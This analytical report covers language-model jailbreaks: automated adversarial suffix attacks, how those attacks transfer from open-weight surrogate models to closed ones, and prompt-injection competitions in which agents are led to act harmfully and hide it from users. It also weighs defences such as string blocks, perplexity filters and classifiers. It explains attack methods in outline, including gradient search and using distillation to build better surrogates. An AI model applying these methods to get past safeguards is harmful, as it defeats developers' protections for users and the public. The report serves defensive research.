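# Patching individual jailbreaks or hardening language models against whole classes of attack

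## The 2023 suffix attacks and three levels of repair

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It is usually a chatbot request that the model would refuse in plain form, wrapped in text that gets the model to answer. Developers can block the particular input someone found, or change the system so that a whole family of inputs stops working, including ones nobody has written yet. Quick repairs were tolerable while people wrote jailbreaks by hand, but in July 2023 a group of researchers automated the writing, and the breadth of a repair began to matter much more.

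### What refusal training leaves open

A large language model learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, much of it scraped from the internet, including objectionable material. The developer then trains the model further before release. In the most common method, people compare candidate answers, and the developer fits a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Refusal training is the part of this process that rewards turning down harmful requests. It works well on obvious cases, so a public chatbot will decline a direct request for bomb instructions.

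The knowledge is still in the model, and an input that avoids the refusal can draw it out. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis, traces this to two causes. First, developers reward the same model for following instructions and for refusing some of them, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. Second, the model learns language from vast and varied text but learns refusals from a much smaller set of examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that refusals therefore overfit to the patterns in their training data and fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, a model may decode a cipher well even though its training contained no refusals written in one. Repairs built from examples have the same problem, because those examples also cover a limited range of inputs.

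### Closed models, open-weight models and transfer

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the user sends text to an interface and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls what happens in between a hidden procedure, which may include several models and some filtering before and after. With an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, anyone can download the parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine its output) and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

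Someone who holds a model's weights can read the exact probability of every possible next word and compute gradients, which show how that probability would shift if the input changed slightly. An attacker can use this information to find changes to a prompt that are likely to lead to a jailbreak, instead of guessing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, points out that a developer cannot patch weights that other people host, and that those people can switch off any extra monitoring.

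An attacker can prepare an attack on an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and then try it on a closed model. The attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was never optimised on.

### The attack of July 2023

People had been writing jailbreaks for about eight months by then, since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They average 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rely on invented characters, pretended authority and similar tricks. They came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one jailbreak, while 28 kept refining theirs for over 100 days.

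The supply of jailbreaks had depended on the patience of a fairly small group. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed that dependence by automating the search. The method left the harmful request unchanged and appended a string of text called an adversarial suffix. A program chose the suffix by trial and improvement on open-weight models. It looked for text that made an answer more likely to open with agreement, because a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. At each step it used gradients to pick promising substitutions, tested a batch of them and kept the best. The resulting strings look mostly like nonsense, with the odd recognisable phrase.

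The team optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, then tried it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model with refusal training, it worked on 84, compared with 35 for the best earlier automated method. Suffixes prepared on small open-weight chatbots also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though success rates varied widely between models. This transfer seems to have surprised the researchers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had been attacking Meta's open model when one of them decided, during a discussion, to try the same thing on ChatGPT.

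Refusal training had prepared models for what Zou and colleagues call "natural" attacks, the sort a person thinks up, but an automated search isn't limited to these. It is also easy to repeat. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues write that providers can often patch a hand-made jailbreak easily, whereas their program can produce a "virtually unlimited" number of attacks. They had warned the companies beforehand and expected some of the exact strings to stop working, but they remained concerned about new ones.

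The program can generate an unlimited number of strings that work on the surrogate, but fewer may work on a particular closed model. Manual attacks also still worked where the suffixes failed. One of the authors took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, reworded them by hand with 30 seconds for each, and got nearly all of them through. Hand-made jailbreaks were also harder to patch in practice than in principle. The earliest of the five most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for more than 240 days.

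### String block, technique fix, class hardening

Suppose an online bookshop configures its chatbot never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. A customer discovers that pasting a string of jumbled words after the question makes the chatbot name the culprit.

The shop can put that tail on a list and reject any message that contains it, which is called a string block. This takes minutes and doesn't affect other users, because nobody else would type it.

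The shop can instead collect three or four such suffixes, have a language model write several hundred more in the same style, and train a filter on them alongside ordinary customer questions. This is a technique fix, which uses a few examples of a method to target its variants.

Class hardening tries to stop a whole family of attacks, including unseen ones. The shop might install a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks each answer as the chatbot produces it, whatever the question looked like, and cuts off any that gives away a culprit. It might also retrain the chatbot itself, for which the standard method is adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a process in which developers construct inputs designed to make a model fail, then train the model to handle them.

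Here is roughly how each repair, with an answer-checking classifier standing in for class hardening, would fare against the customer's next attempts.

| Attempt | String block | Technique fix | Class hardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original tail | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| A freshly generated jumbled tail | misses it | usually stops it | stops it |
| "Play the detective and read out your final speech" | misses it | misses it | usually stops it |
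| A request for the name in a private code | misses it | misses it | may miss it |

Repairs differ in how much unseen material they cover. "Patch" and "harden" are the ends of a scale, and most real fixes fall somewhere between them. Providers seldom publish where their own fixes fall, but outsiders can sometimes find out by changing the attack slightly. Shen and colleagues did this with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, in which an undisclosed safeguard had pushed about 71% of their collected jailbreaks below a 10% success rate. They took the most effective prompts, which still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and changed a few of the words. The success rate rose to 51.7% with 1% of the words changed, 77.8% with 5%, and 85.7% with 10%. The safeguard covered known texts much better than paraphrases of them, which puts it towards the string-blocking end of the scale.

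Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured the middle of the scale directly. They gave a defence one example of each of six jailbreak techniques, let it generate similar ones to learn from, and tested it on fresh attacks of the same kind and on altered variants. Their best defence, a retrained input filter, cut successful attacks by a factor of more than 240 on the same kind and more than 15 on the variants. Both reductions are large, but the defence worked less well on attacks further from the examples. Even the variants were similar to the examples, so a wholly new technique would be a harder test. For the technique that hides a request in a code, for instance, the examples used a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers, and the variant used Morse code.

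Hardening also has limits, which depend on how the defender defines the class of attack. The bookshop's answer-checker defines it by content and covers any spoiler, however the customer obtained it. Adversarial training against nonsense suffixes defines it by the form of the attack, so the role-playing customer's trick might still work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, built at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that define the class by content. The team generated training data from written rules about permitted and forbidden subjects, such as chemical weapons, but also mixed in known jailbreak techniques, so examples still shape what the classifiers catch. Defending against a class limited to chemical weapons gives no protection on other subjects.

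### Attack success rate and false refusal

A broader fix also affects more harmless messages. The bookshop's answer-checker might cut off a reply about a real murder trial, or a critic's remark that the ending disappoints. Judging a defence therefore takes at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

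Suppose a tester sends the bookshop's chatbot 200 requests for endings, each with a jumbled suffix, and 120 succeed, an attack success rate of 60%. After a repair, only 6 succeed, so the rate falls to 3%. The tester also sends 1,000 ordinary questions. The old system blocked 10 of them and the new one blocks 45, so the false refusal rate has risen from 1% to 4.5%. If the shop gets 5,000 ordinary questions a day, the repair turns away 175 more honest customers daily, probably far more people than ever tried to cheat. Either rate is easy to make perfect on its own. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

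Sharma and colleagues report both kinds of figure for their own system. With the improved classifiers, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Peng and colleagues instead set their retrained filter's blocking threshold so that it refused as often as the original system had, which makes the fall in attack success easier to interpret.

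An attack success rate also depends on two choices that the figure alone doesn't show. The first is what counts as success. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, sometimes relying on human judgement, so a confident but useless recipe could pass. The second is the number of tries. Zou and colleagues reported results for single suffixes and for a set of suffixes, where one success was enough, and the rate for the set is higher. If each attempt on the repaired bookshop has an independent 3% chance of success, a customer who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^50). Real attempts aren't independent, and a patient attacker learns from the failures, which can raise the chance further.

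### Two meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" meant something different in the 2023 attack than in later work on classifiers. Zou and colleagues called a suffix universal if the same string worked on many requests, whatever their subject, and used "transferable" for suffixes that worked on many models.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in one domain and extracts detailed, specific harmful information. The approach can be a method, even an automated one, that produces different text each time. They are concerned about people without training who want to carry out a long technical process. Such people need help at nearly every step and cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, so a few jailbreaks that yield vague answers are of little use to them. Davies, in *State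 of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, contrasts a model that says something toxic once with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information".

A universal suffix can easily fall short of the later definition of a universal jailbreak. It might score well in the 2023 sense by getting a compliant opening and two thin paragraphs from the model on every subject, without producing usable instructions for any of them. A method that unlocks only biology does count as a universal jailbreak under the later definition.

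A universal jailbreak either exists or doesn't, so testers often report how long it took to find one. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested. It compared two leading systems released six months apart on biological misuse requests. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness, and the later one took more than 7 hours and a newly developed attack.

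## How far attacks built on open models carry over to closed ones

Seven hours is a long time for an expert to spend on one jailbreak. Transfer is an easier route because attackers search for the jailbreak on a surrogate model, where the closed model's provider can't see the search or limit its length. If transfer were reliable, every new open-weight model would be a new source of attacks on every closed one, and patches for known attacks would always lag behind. If transfer mostly fails, attackers have to work on the closed model itself, where the provider can watch them.

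### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues prepared their suffixes on two families of small open-weight chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tried 388 harmful requests on five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM-2. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked (three separate ones and a fourth made by joining them).

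| Closed model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

Success rates depended heavily on which open models served as surrogates for building the attack. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude Instant 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly. A long suffix made by joining several others worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of requests to GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification. Searching longer for a suffix could also lower the success rate, because the suffix can overfit to the surrogate.

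The figures aren't quite comparable across models. For PaLM-2, the team counted a success if any of several randomly sampled answers complied, whereas the settings for GPT and Claude gave one fixed answer per prompt. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that screened requests before they reached the model. The team did get Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adding a hand-written step before the suffix.

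The attacks succeeded most often against GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, meaning a model trained on another's outputs to imitate it. Researchers who attack image classifiers had already shown that attacks often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models.

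This makes the low figure for Claude 2 hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made the model harder to attack, or Claude 2 may have had less in common with the surrogates. To distinguish between these explanations, Zou and colleagues proposed making distilled copies of Claude and GPT-4, preparing attacks on the copies, and seeing whether the success rates go up.

### Failed transfers and claims of stronger ones

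In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open-weight models and found that a suffix that worked on one often did little on another. The type of alignment training made a large difference. Models trained on people's preferences were very hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimized directly against them. Models trained only to imitate sample answers refused plain harmful requests but complied when a suffix was added.

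*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, reports a similar contrast. A suffix search run directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 77% for a Mistral model, and the paper credits Meta's preference-based training for the difference. But Meta had also used preference training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which the 2023 search reached 84%, and OpenAI had used it on GPT-3.5. Preference training can evidently make a model much harder to attack, but some models trained this way are still easy to attack.

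Other researchers have reported stronger transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) lists several examples, including a 2024 method by Liu, Zhou and Yan that nearly doubled success rates across models and another from that year by Xiao and colleagues that often worked on GPT-4 and Claude. The highest figures tend to come from GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with one suffix prepared on Vicuna. It also beat earlier searches on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models, but its success rates there were still low.

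*SALSA* (2026) reports attack success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo of 99% for its own method and 98% for an earlier one, AmpleGCG-Plus. Both methods used 100 suffixes per request, so these figures are weak evidence of how well any single suffix transfers. On GPT-4o, a version of AmpleGCG-Plus reached only 22%, and its results depended heavily on which models its training suffixes came from.

A high attack success rate on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about other closed models, especially when the attacker developed the suffix on Vicuna. GPT-3.5 is old and, if the distillation explanation is right, unusually similar to Vicuna.

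### Why an attack on one model works on another

There are two main explanations for why attacks transfer between models. One is that the models learned from the same material, either because their developers used similar text or because one model learned from another's answers. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between any language models with similar training sources, since their suffixes had some success even on Bard and Claude. The other explanation is that the models process text in similar ways internally. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, before producing an answer. If two models represent the same inputs similarly, text that exploits a flaw in one may well exploit it in the other. The two explanations are compatible, because shared training material can give models similar representations.

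An early version of the second idea appeared within weeks of the 2023 attack. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined how GPT-2, a small older model, represents nonsense strings found by an automated search. The representation of such a string was close to that of the text the search was meant to elicit, and to those of other sentences with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that the model treats the string as meaningful text, although it looks like gibberish to a person. The paper didn't test transfer, which it called an open problem.

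Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model got the same 10,329 jailbreaks, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers to every jailbreak and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it contained. They define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest.

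To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to its own in each model. Their similarity score is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 140 different prompts, and the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

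The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

This is only a correlation, and models can be similar for many reasons, such as having the same developer. So Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity deliberately. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) on the other's answers to harmless requests, and added some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that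 were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, whether they were existing jailbreaks or suffixes optimised on the student.

That is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, and it supports their guess about Vicuna. It also means an attacker may be able to build a better surrogate without ever sending the target a harmful request. Angell and colleagues conclude that strengthening the safeguards inside a model's weights can't fix this, and they recommend separate classifiers. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which showed that distillation increases transfer but tested only open-weight targets. It didn't show how often attacks would transfer to a well-defended closed model.

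Transfer depends on the request as well as the models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer in many settings. One is a property of the request before anyone adds a suffix, so attacks may transfer more easily for some requests than for others, whichever suffix the attacker uses.

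### Transfer to the closed models of 2025 and 2026

Attack suffixes prepared on other models do much worse on recent closed models than they did on GPT-3.5. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested a range of attacks on two OpenAI models. On GPT-4.1, the suffixes succeeded 31.33% of the time, about twice the 16.33% rate for plain harmful requests with no attack. On GPT-5, neither the suffixes nor any of the other established attacks ever succeeded. The paper's own attack succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5, though a simpler version of it managed only 1.67%. The 18.67% was reported by the attack's inventors, but it suggests that the other methods failed partly because they are older.

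Much of the other recent evidence concerns prompt injection, a related but distinct kind of attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. The action may be one the model would ordinarily perform, like marking an email as read, so resisting an injection depends partly on knowing whose instructions to follow. Success rates for injections therefore don't translate directly into success rates for jailbreaks, but they do show whether a text tuned on one model affects another.

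*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used the 2023 search method to optimise injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It then tested them on seven other models, using only 20 task pairs on which the attack had worked at least sometimes against Qwen3-4B. On a larger Qwen model, injections tuned to a single task succeeded 24.7% of the time and universal ones 36.0%. Both kinds stayed below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though universal injections reached 7.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test is small, but the pattern fits the similarity explanation, since models in one family share much of their training. The universal injections were weaker than the single-task ones on Qwen3-4B (47.5% against 61.3%) but transferred better within the family, which fits the 2023 observation that a suffix can become too specialised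 to the model it was optimised on.

The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the competition with help from AI developers and government institutes. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user.

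The organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded against a large Qwen model but had not transferred to any closed model. These are a selected subset, so they don't show that attacks on Qwen generally fail on closed models. The organisers also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. Those found on Qwen succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models, some of them closed. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the competition (8.5% of attempts), and 45% of all the re-run attacks worked on it.

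Attacks tended to carry over from robust models to vulnerable ones and seldom the other way, whether the models were open or closed. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. A separate benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), shows the same asymmetry. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

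Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for vulnerable models. The competition may exaggerate transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another. It also didn't test all of a real product's defences, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters. Still, open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable ones in the competition, so the asymmetry makes them poor surrogates for preparing attacks on the most robust closed models.

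### Surrogates, automated queries and people

The three main ways to produce a new attack are to optimise it on a surrogate, to have a program query the closed model directly and adjust each attempt based on the previous answer, and to have a person devise it. Attackers have used surrogates for the filters around a model as well as for the model itself.

Automated querying lets the attack adapt to the real target, but it costs money and risks exposure, since every failed attempt passes through the provider's systems. In the tests on GPT-4.1, two older programs of this kind, PAIR and TAP, succeeded 41.00% and 43.33% of the time, somewhat more often than the transferred suffixes. Neither succeeded on GPT-5.

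Newer programs do better. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for successes. Training against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, raised the share of cases in which the attacker got through within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded in only 7.3% of cases against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. Part of that drop is due to Sol's greater robustness. The team couldn't afford to train against Sol, so nobody knows how much of the gap direct querying would have closed. Still, the attacker gained a lot from practising on its target, and little of that gain may carry over even to a model from the same company.

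Human attackers' success is harder to measure because it depends on who is trying. In the same tests as PAIR and TAP, a fixed collection of old hand-written jailbreaks succeeded only 4.33% of the time on GPT-4.1, less often than plain requests. A skilled person working on a particular system can do better. Davies and his team have yet to test a system they couldn't break. With one model, they needed about five hours on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the difference to the provider's targeted investment in preventing biological misuse.

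Skill also seems to be concentrated in a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of them a single participant had written every attack. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A person who finds an idea that general can use it against many systems without any optimisation.

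Against the most robust closed models, the evidence favours skilled people, followed by programs that can query the target, with attacks transferred from surrogate models a long way behind. This ranking is tentative, because nobody seems to have given all three methods equal time and money against the same current system. Transferred attacks still succeed fairly often against older or less robust closed models. The methods also combine well. Zou and colleagues needed a hand-written step to get their suffixes past Claude 2, and a program can rewrite a human idea far faster than a person can. Stopping transferred suffixes is therefore the easiest of the three tests for a defence, at least if the model behind it was already robust.

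## Blocking the published strings

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic first had to deal with transferred suffixes, and they had only a few days to prepare. Zou and colleagues published their paper on Thursday 27 July 2023, and Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they had disclosed their methods to the companies earlier that week. The paper printed some working suffixes, but the researchers held others back to limit misuse.

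### What the companies did

On the day of publication, Willison (2023) reported in a short blog post, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that one of the printed strings worked on ChatGPT when he tried it through a tool he had written. The tool may have bypassed checks on the ChatGPT website, since Zou and colleagues warn that the API and the public page can behave differently.

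Six days later, WIRED's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that all three chatbot companies had introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper. But Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-author of the paper, gave WIRED a few new strings that still jailbroke ChatGPT and Bard, and said his team had thousands more. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* noted that the string WIRED had printed no longer worked in ChatGPT.

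The companies' statements were general and did not explain how the blocks worked. OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the company was working on "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks reveal. Google's spokesperson said Bard already had important guardrails, which the company would keep improving. Anthropic's interim head of policy said it was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the model itself and with extra layers of defence.

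The fullest account of the mechanism comes from an outsider, Kolter (2023). In his December talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, he said he didn't think anyone had done more than add a regex (a short pattern that a program looks for in text) for the exact string in the press coverage. He guessed that the companies did this only because so many people were sending that one string.

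This is narrower than WIRED's report of blocks against the paper's exploits, and Kolter's demonstration supports the narrower version. He began the talk by getting ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to explain how to hot-wire a car, using a suffix that starts with the same words as the ChatGPT example in the July paper's appendix. It worked on the first attempt, although he had warned that it succeeded only about half the time. So, more than four months after publication, either OpenAI wasn't blocking every string in the paper or a small alteration was enough to get past the block.

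Anthropic may have done more. WIRED named only ChatGPT and Bard as products the new strings worked on. Kolter said something seemed to be protecting Claude 2, and that Anthropic had since extended it to Claude 1, which had become much harder to attack. His team could still break it with some manual work.

### Exact and fuzzy matching

The simplest string block is an exact match against a list of known strings. A slightly better version ignores differences such as capital letters and extra spaces. Changing one word is enough to escape either version.

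A fuzzy match looks for close copies instead. One way is to cut the known string into overlapping runs of four characters and count how many appear in the new message. A string of 100 characters has 97 such runs. Changing one character alters at most four of them, so the copy shares about 96% of its runs with the original. Changing ten scattered characters leaves at least about 59%. A filter that rejects anything above 50% would catch both copies, but it would almost certainly miss a suffix from a fresh search, because two unrelated strings of nonsense have few runs in common.

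Altering a suffix can also make the attack fail. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) randomly split the input into smaller tokens than the model would normally use, without changing the text. Success rates fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, the two models on which they had prepared the suffixes. A suffix seems to depend partly on its exact tokens, so editing a published one to get past a filter may stop it from working. Shen and colleagues found that hand-written jailbreaks hold up better when reworded.

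### Training on the known strings

A provider could instead add the published strings to the model's training data, each attached to a harmful request and followed by a refusal. The model might then learn to refuse similar strings too. When an audience member asked Kolter about this, he said an attacker with access to the weights would simply find a different string. He thought a closed model would be harder to attack, because suffixes prepared on the old surrogate wouldn't transfer to the retrained model without further work. The attacker could then distill a new surrogate from the retrained model, but Kolter didn't know whether that would succeed. Angell and colleagues have since shown that distillation makes attacks transfer better, at least between open-weight models.

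Training on one kind of attack may give no protection against another. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions mixed with hand-written attacks, which it was trained to refuse. Adversarial suffixes still succeeded 95–96% of the time, the same as without the extra training. This is weak evidence about training on the suffixes themselves, which the team left out because generating enough of them would have taken too much computation. The training also barely taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests, 89–94% of which still succeeded.

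### Perplexity filters

Matching and training both start from known strings. A perplexity filter needs no examples, because it looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The model reads the message one token at a time and gives the probability it had assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. For a message of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

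where xᵢ is the i-th token and the sum runs over all n of them. This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together and raising the product to the power −1/n. The filter flags the message if the perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

If an ordinary phrase has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is 0.0025^(−1/4), or about 4.5. The model's average uncertainty per token is then about the same as in a choice between four or five equally likely tokens. Four tokens of nonsense might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of about 1,780. Any threshold between these two perplexities separates the phrases.

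A filter can mistake a typo for an attack, especially in a short message. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2 to score the sentence "This film is good" and got 137. Doubling the final letter raised the score to 1,045, although any reader would still understand the sentence.

Long messages cause the opposite problem, because the average can hide a suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens have an average log-perplexity of 1.5 and a 20-token nonsense suffix averages 7.5, the whole message averages 2.7, a perplexity of only about 15. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the message if any stretch scores too high. A ten-token window inside the suffix still averages 7.5.

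Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five small open-weight models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled, so every plain request in the set passed and the model itself had to refuse it. The filters caught practically every request with a suffix. In the worst case, about 1% got past the plain filter on one model.

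The filters also flagged many harmless messages. On ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed one 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. At 8.9%, a bookshop that gets 5,000 harmless questions a day would turn away about 440 of them. Jain and colleagues call rejecting one in ten harmless messages untenable.

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" suggests sending flagged messages to another defence instead of rejecting them. One option is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the message and usually drops the nonsense string. With ChatGPT as the rewriter, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 5% of the time instead of 79%, the same rate as harmful requests with no added string. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for harmful requests alone. Paraphrasing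 made the models' answers to harmless instructions roughly 10–15% worse. If only messages flagged by a perplexity filter were paraphrased, about a tenth of honest users would get worse answers instead of all of them.

A perplexity filter is a form of class hardening because it targets unreadable text in general, including strings nobody has generated yet. It would cover most of Kolter's thousands of strings. If his new strings were as garbled as the published ones, an effective filter should have stopped them, so ChatGPT and Bard probably weren't using one in early August 2023.

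Readable attacks fall outside the class that perplexity filters target. A role-playing jailbreak consists of ordinary sentences, and a language model assigns them about the same probability as any other story. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on injections against Gemini. It needed little extra computation and worked very well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics could also trigger it, which is a problem for an assistant that handles all three.

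Machine-made attacks can be readable too. Kolter said his team's random search had repeatedly found a phrase that people were already using in hand-written jailbreaks. An attacker can also make the search prefer probable text, but when Jain and colleagues tried this, the search struggled to find strings that were both probable and effective. Its best compromise was a ten-token suffix that succeeded 52% of the time and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a later attack whose strings had much lower perplexity than natural text. The filter's protection in 2023 was therefore partly due to the weakness of the search programs available then.

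### How many attacks are open at once

OpenAI's statement described fixing weaknesses as new attacks reveal them. To estimate how much protection this gives, suppose people report new working attacks at random moments, at an average rate of r per week, and the provider closes each one W weeks after it appears. The attacks open at any moment are those that appeared in the last W weeks, so there are rW of them on average. If the arrivals are independent, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that none is open is e^(−rW) and the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−rW).

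If ten new attacks appear each week and each stays open for three days, then rW is 10 × 3/7, or about 4.3 open attacks on average, and the chance that at least one is open is 98.6%. If the fixes also stop 90% of later attacks before they work, as a fix that generalises from a few examples might, only one new attack a week gets through. The average then falls to 0.43 and the chance to 35%.

| Time each attack stays open | Average open, exact fixes | Chance of at least one | Average open, fixes that stop 90% | Chance of at least one |
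| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 4.3 | 98.6% | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 76% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 hour | 0.06 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The numbers are invented, but the formula shows that faster patching and broader defenses can substitute for each other. Stopping 90% of new attacks has the same effect as patching ten times faster, in 7.2 hours instead of three days. With exact fixes alone, the provider would have to patch each attack within about 52 minutes to bring the chance below 5%.

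The model leaves out two things that make the provider's task harder. Attacks tend to arrive in bursts, because one new method can produce thousands of strings in an afternoon. Attackers also react to fixes, so a fix that stops 90% of this month's attacks may stop fewer of next month's. But holding the 90% constant may also be too pessimistic, because a provider that keeps adding different fixes might gradually cover more.

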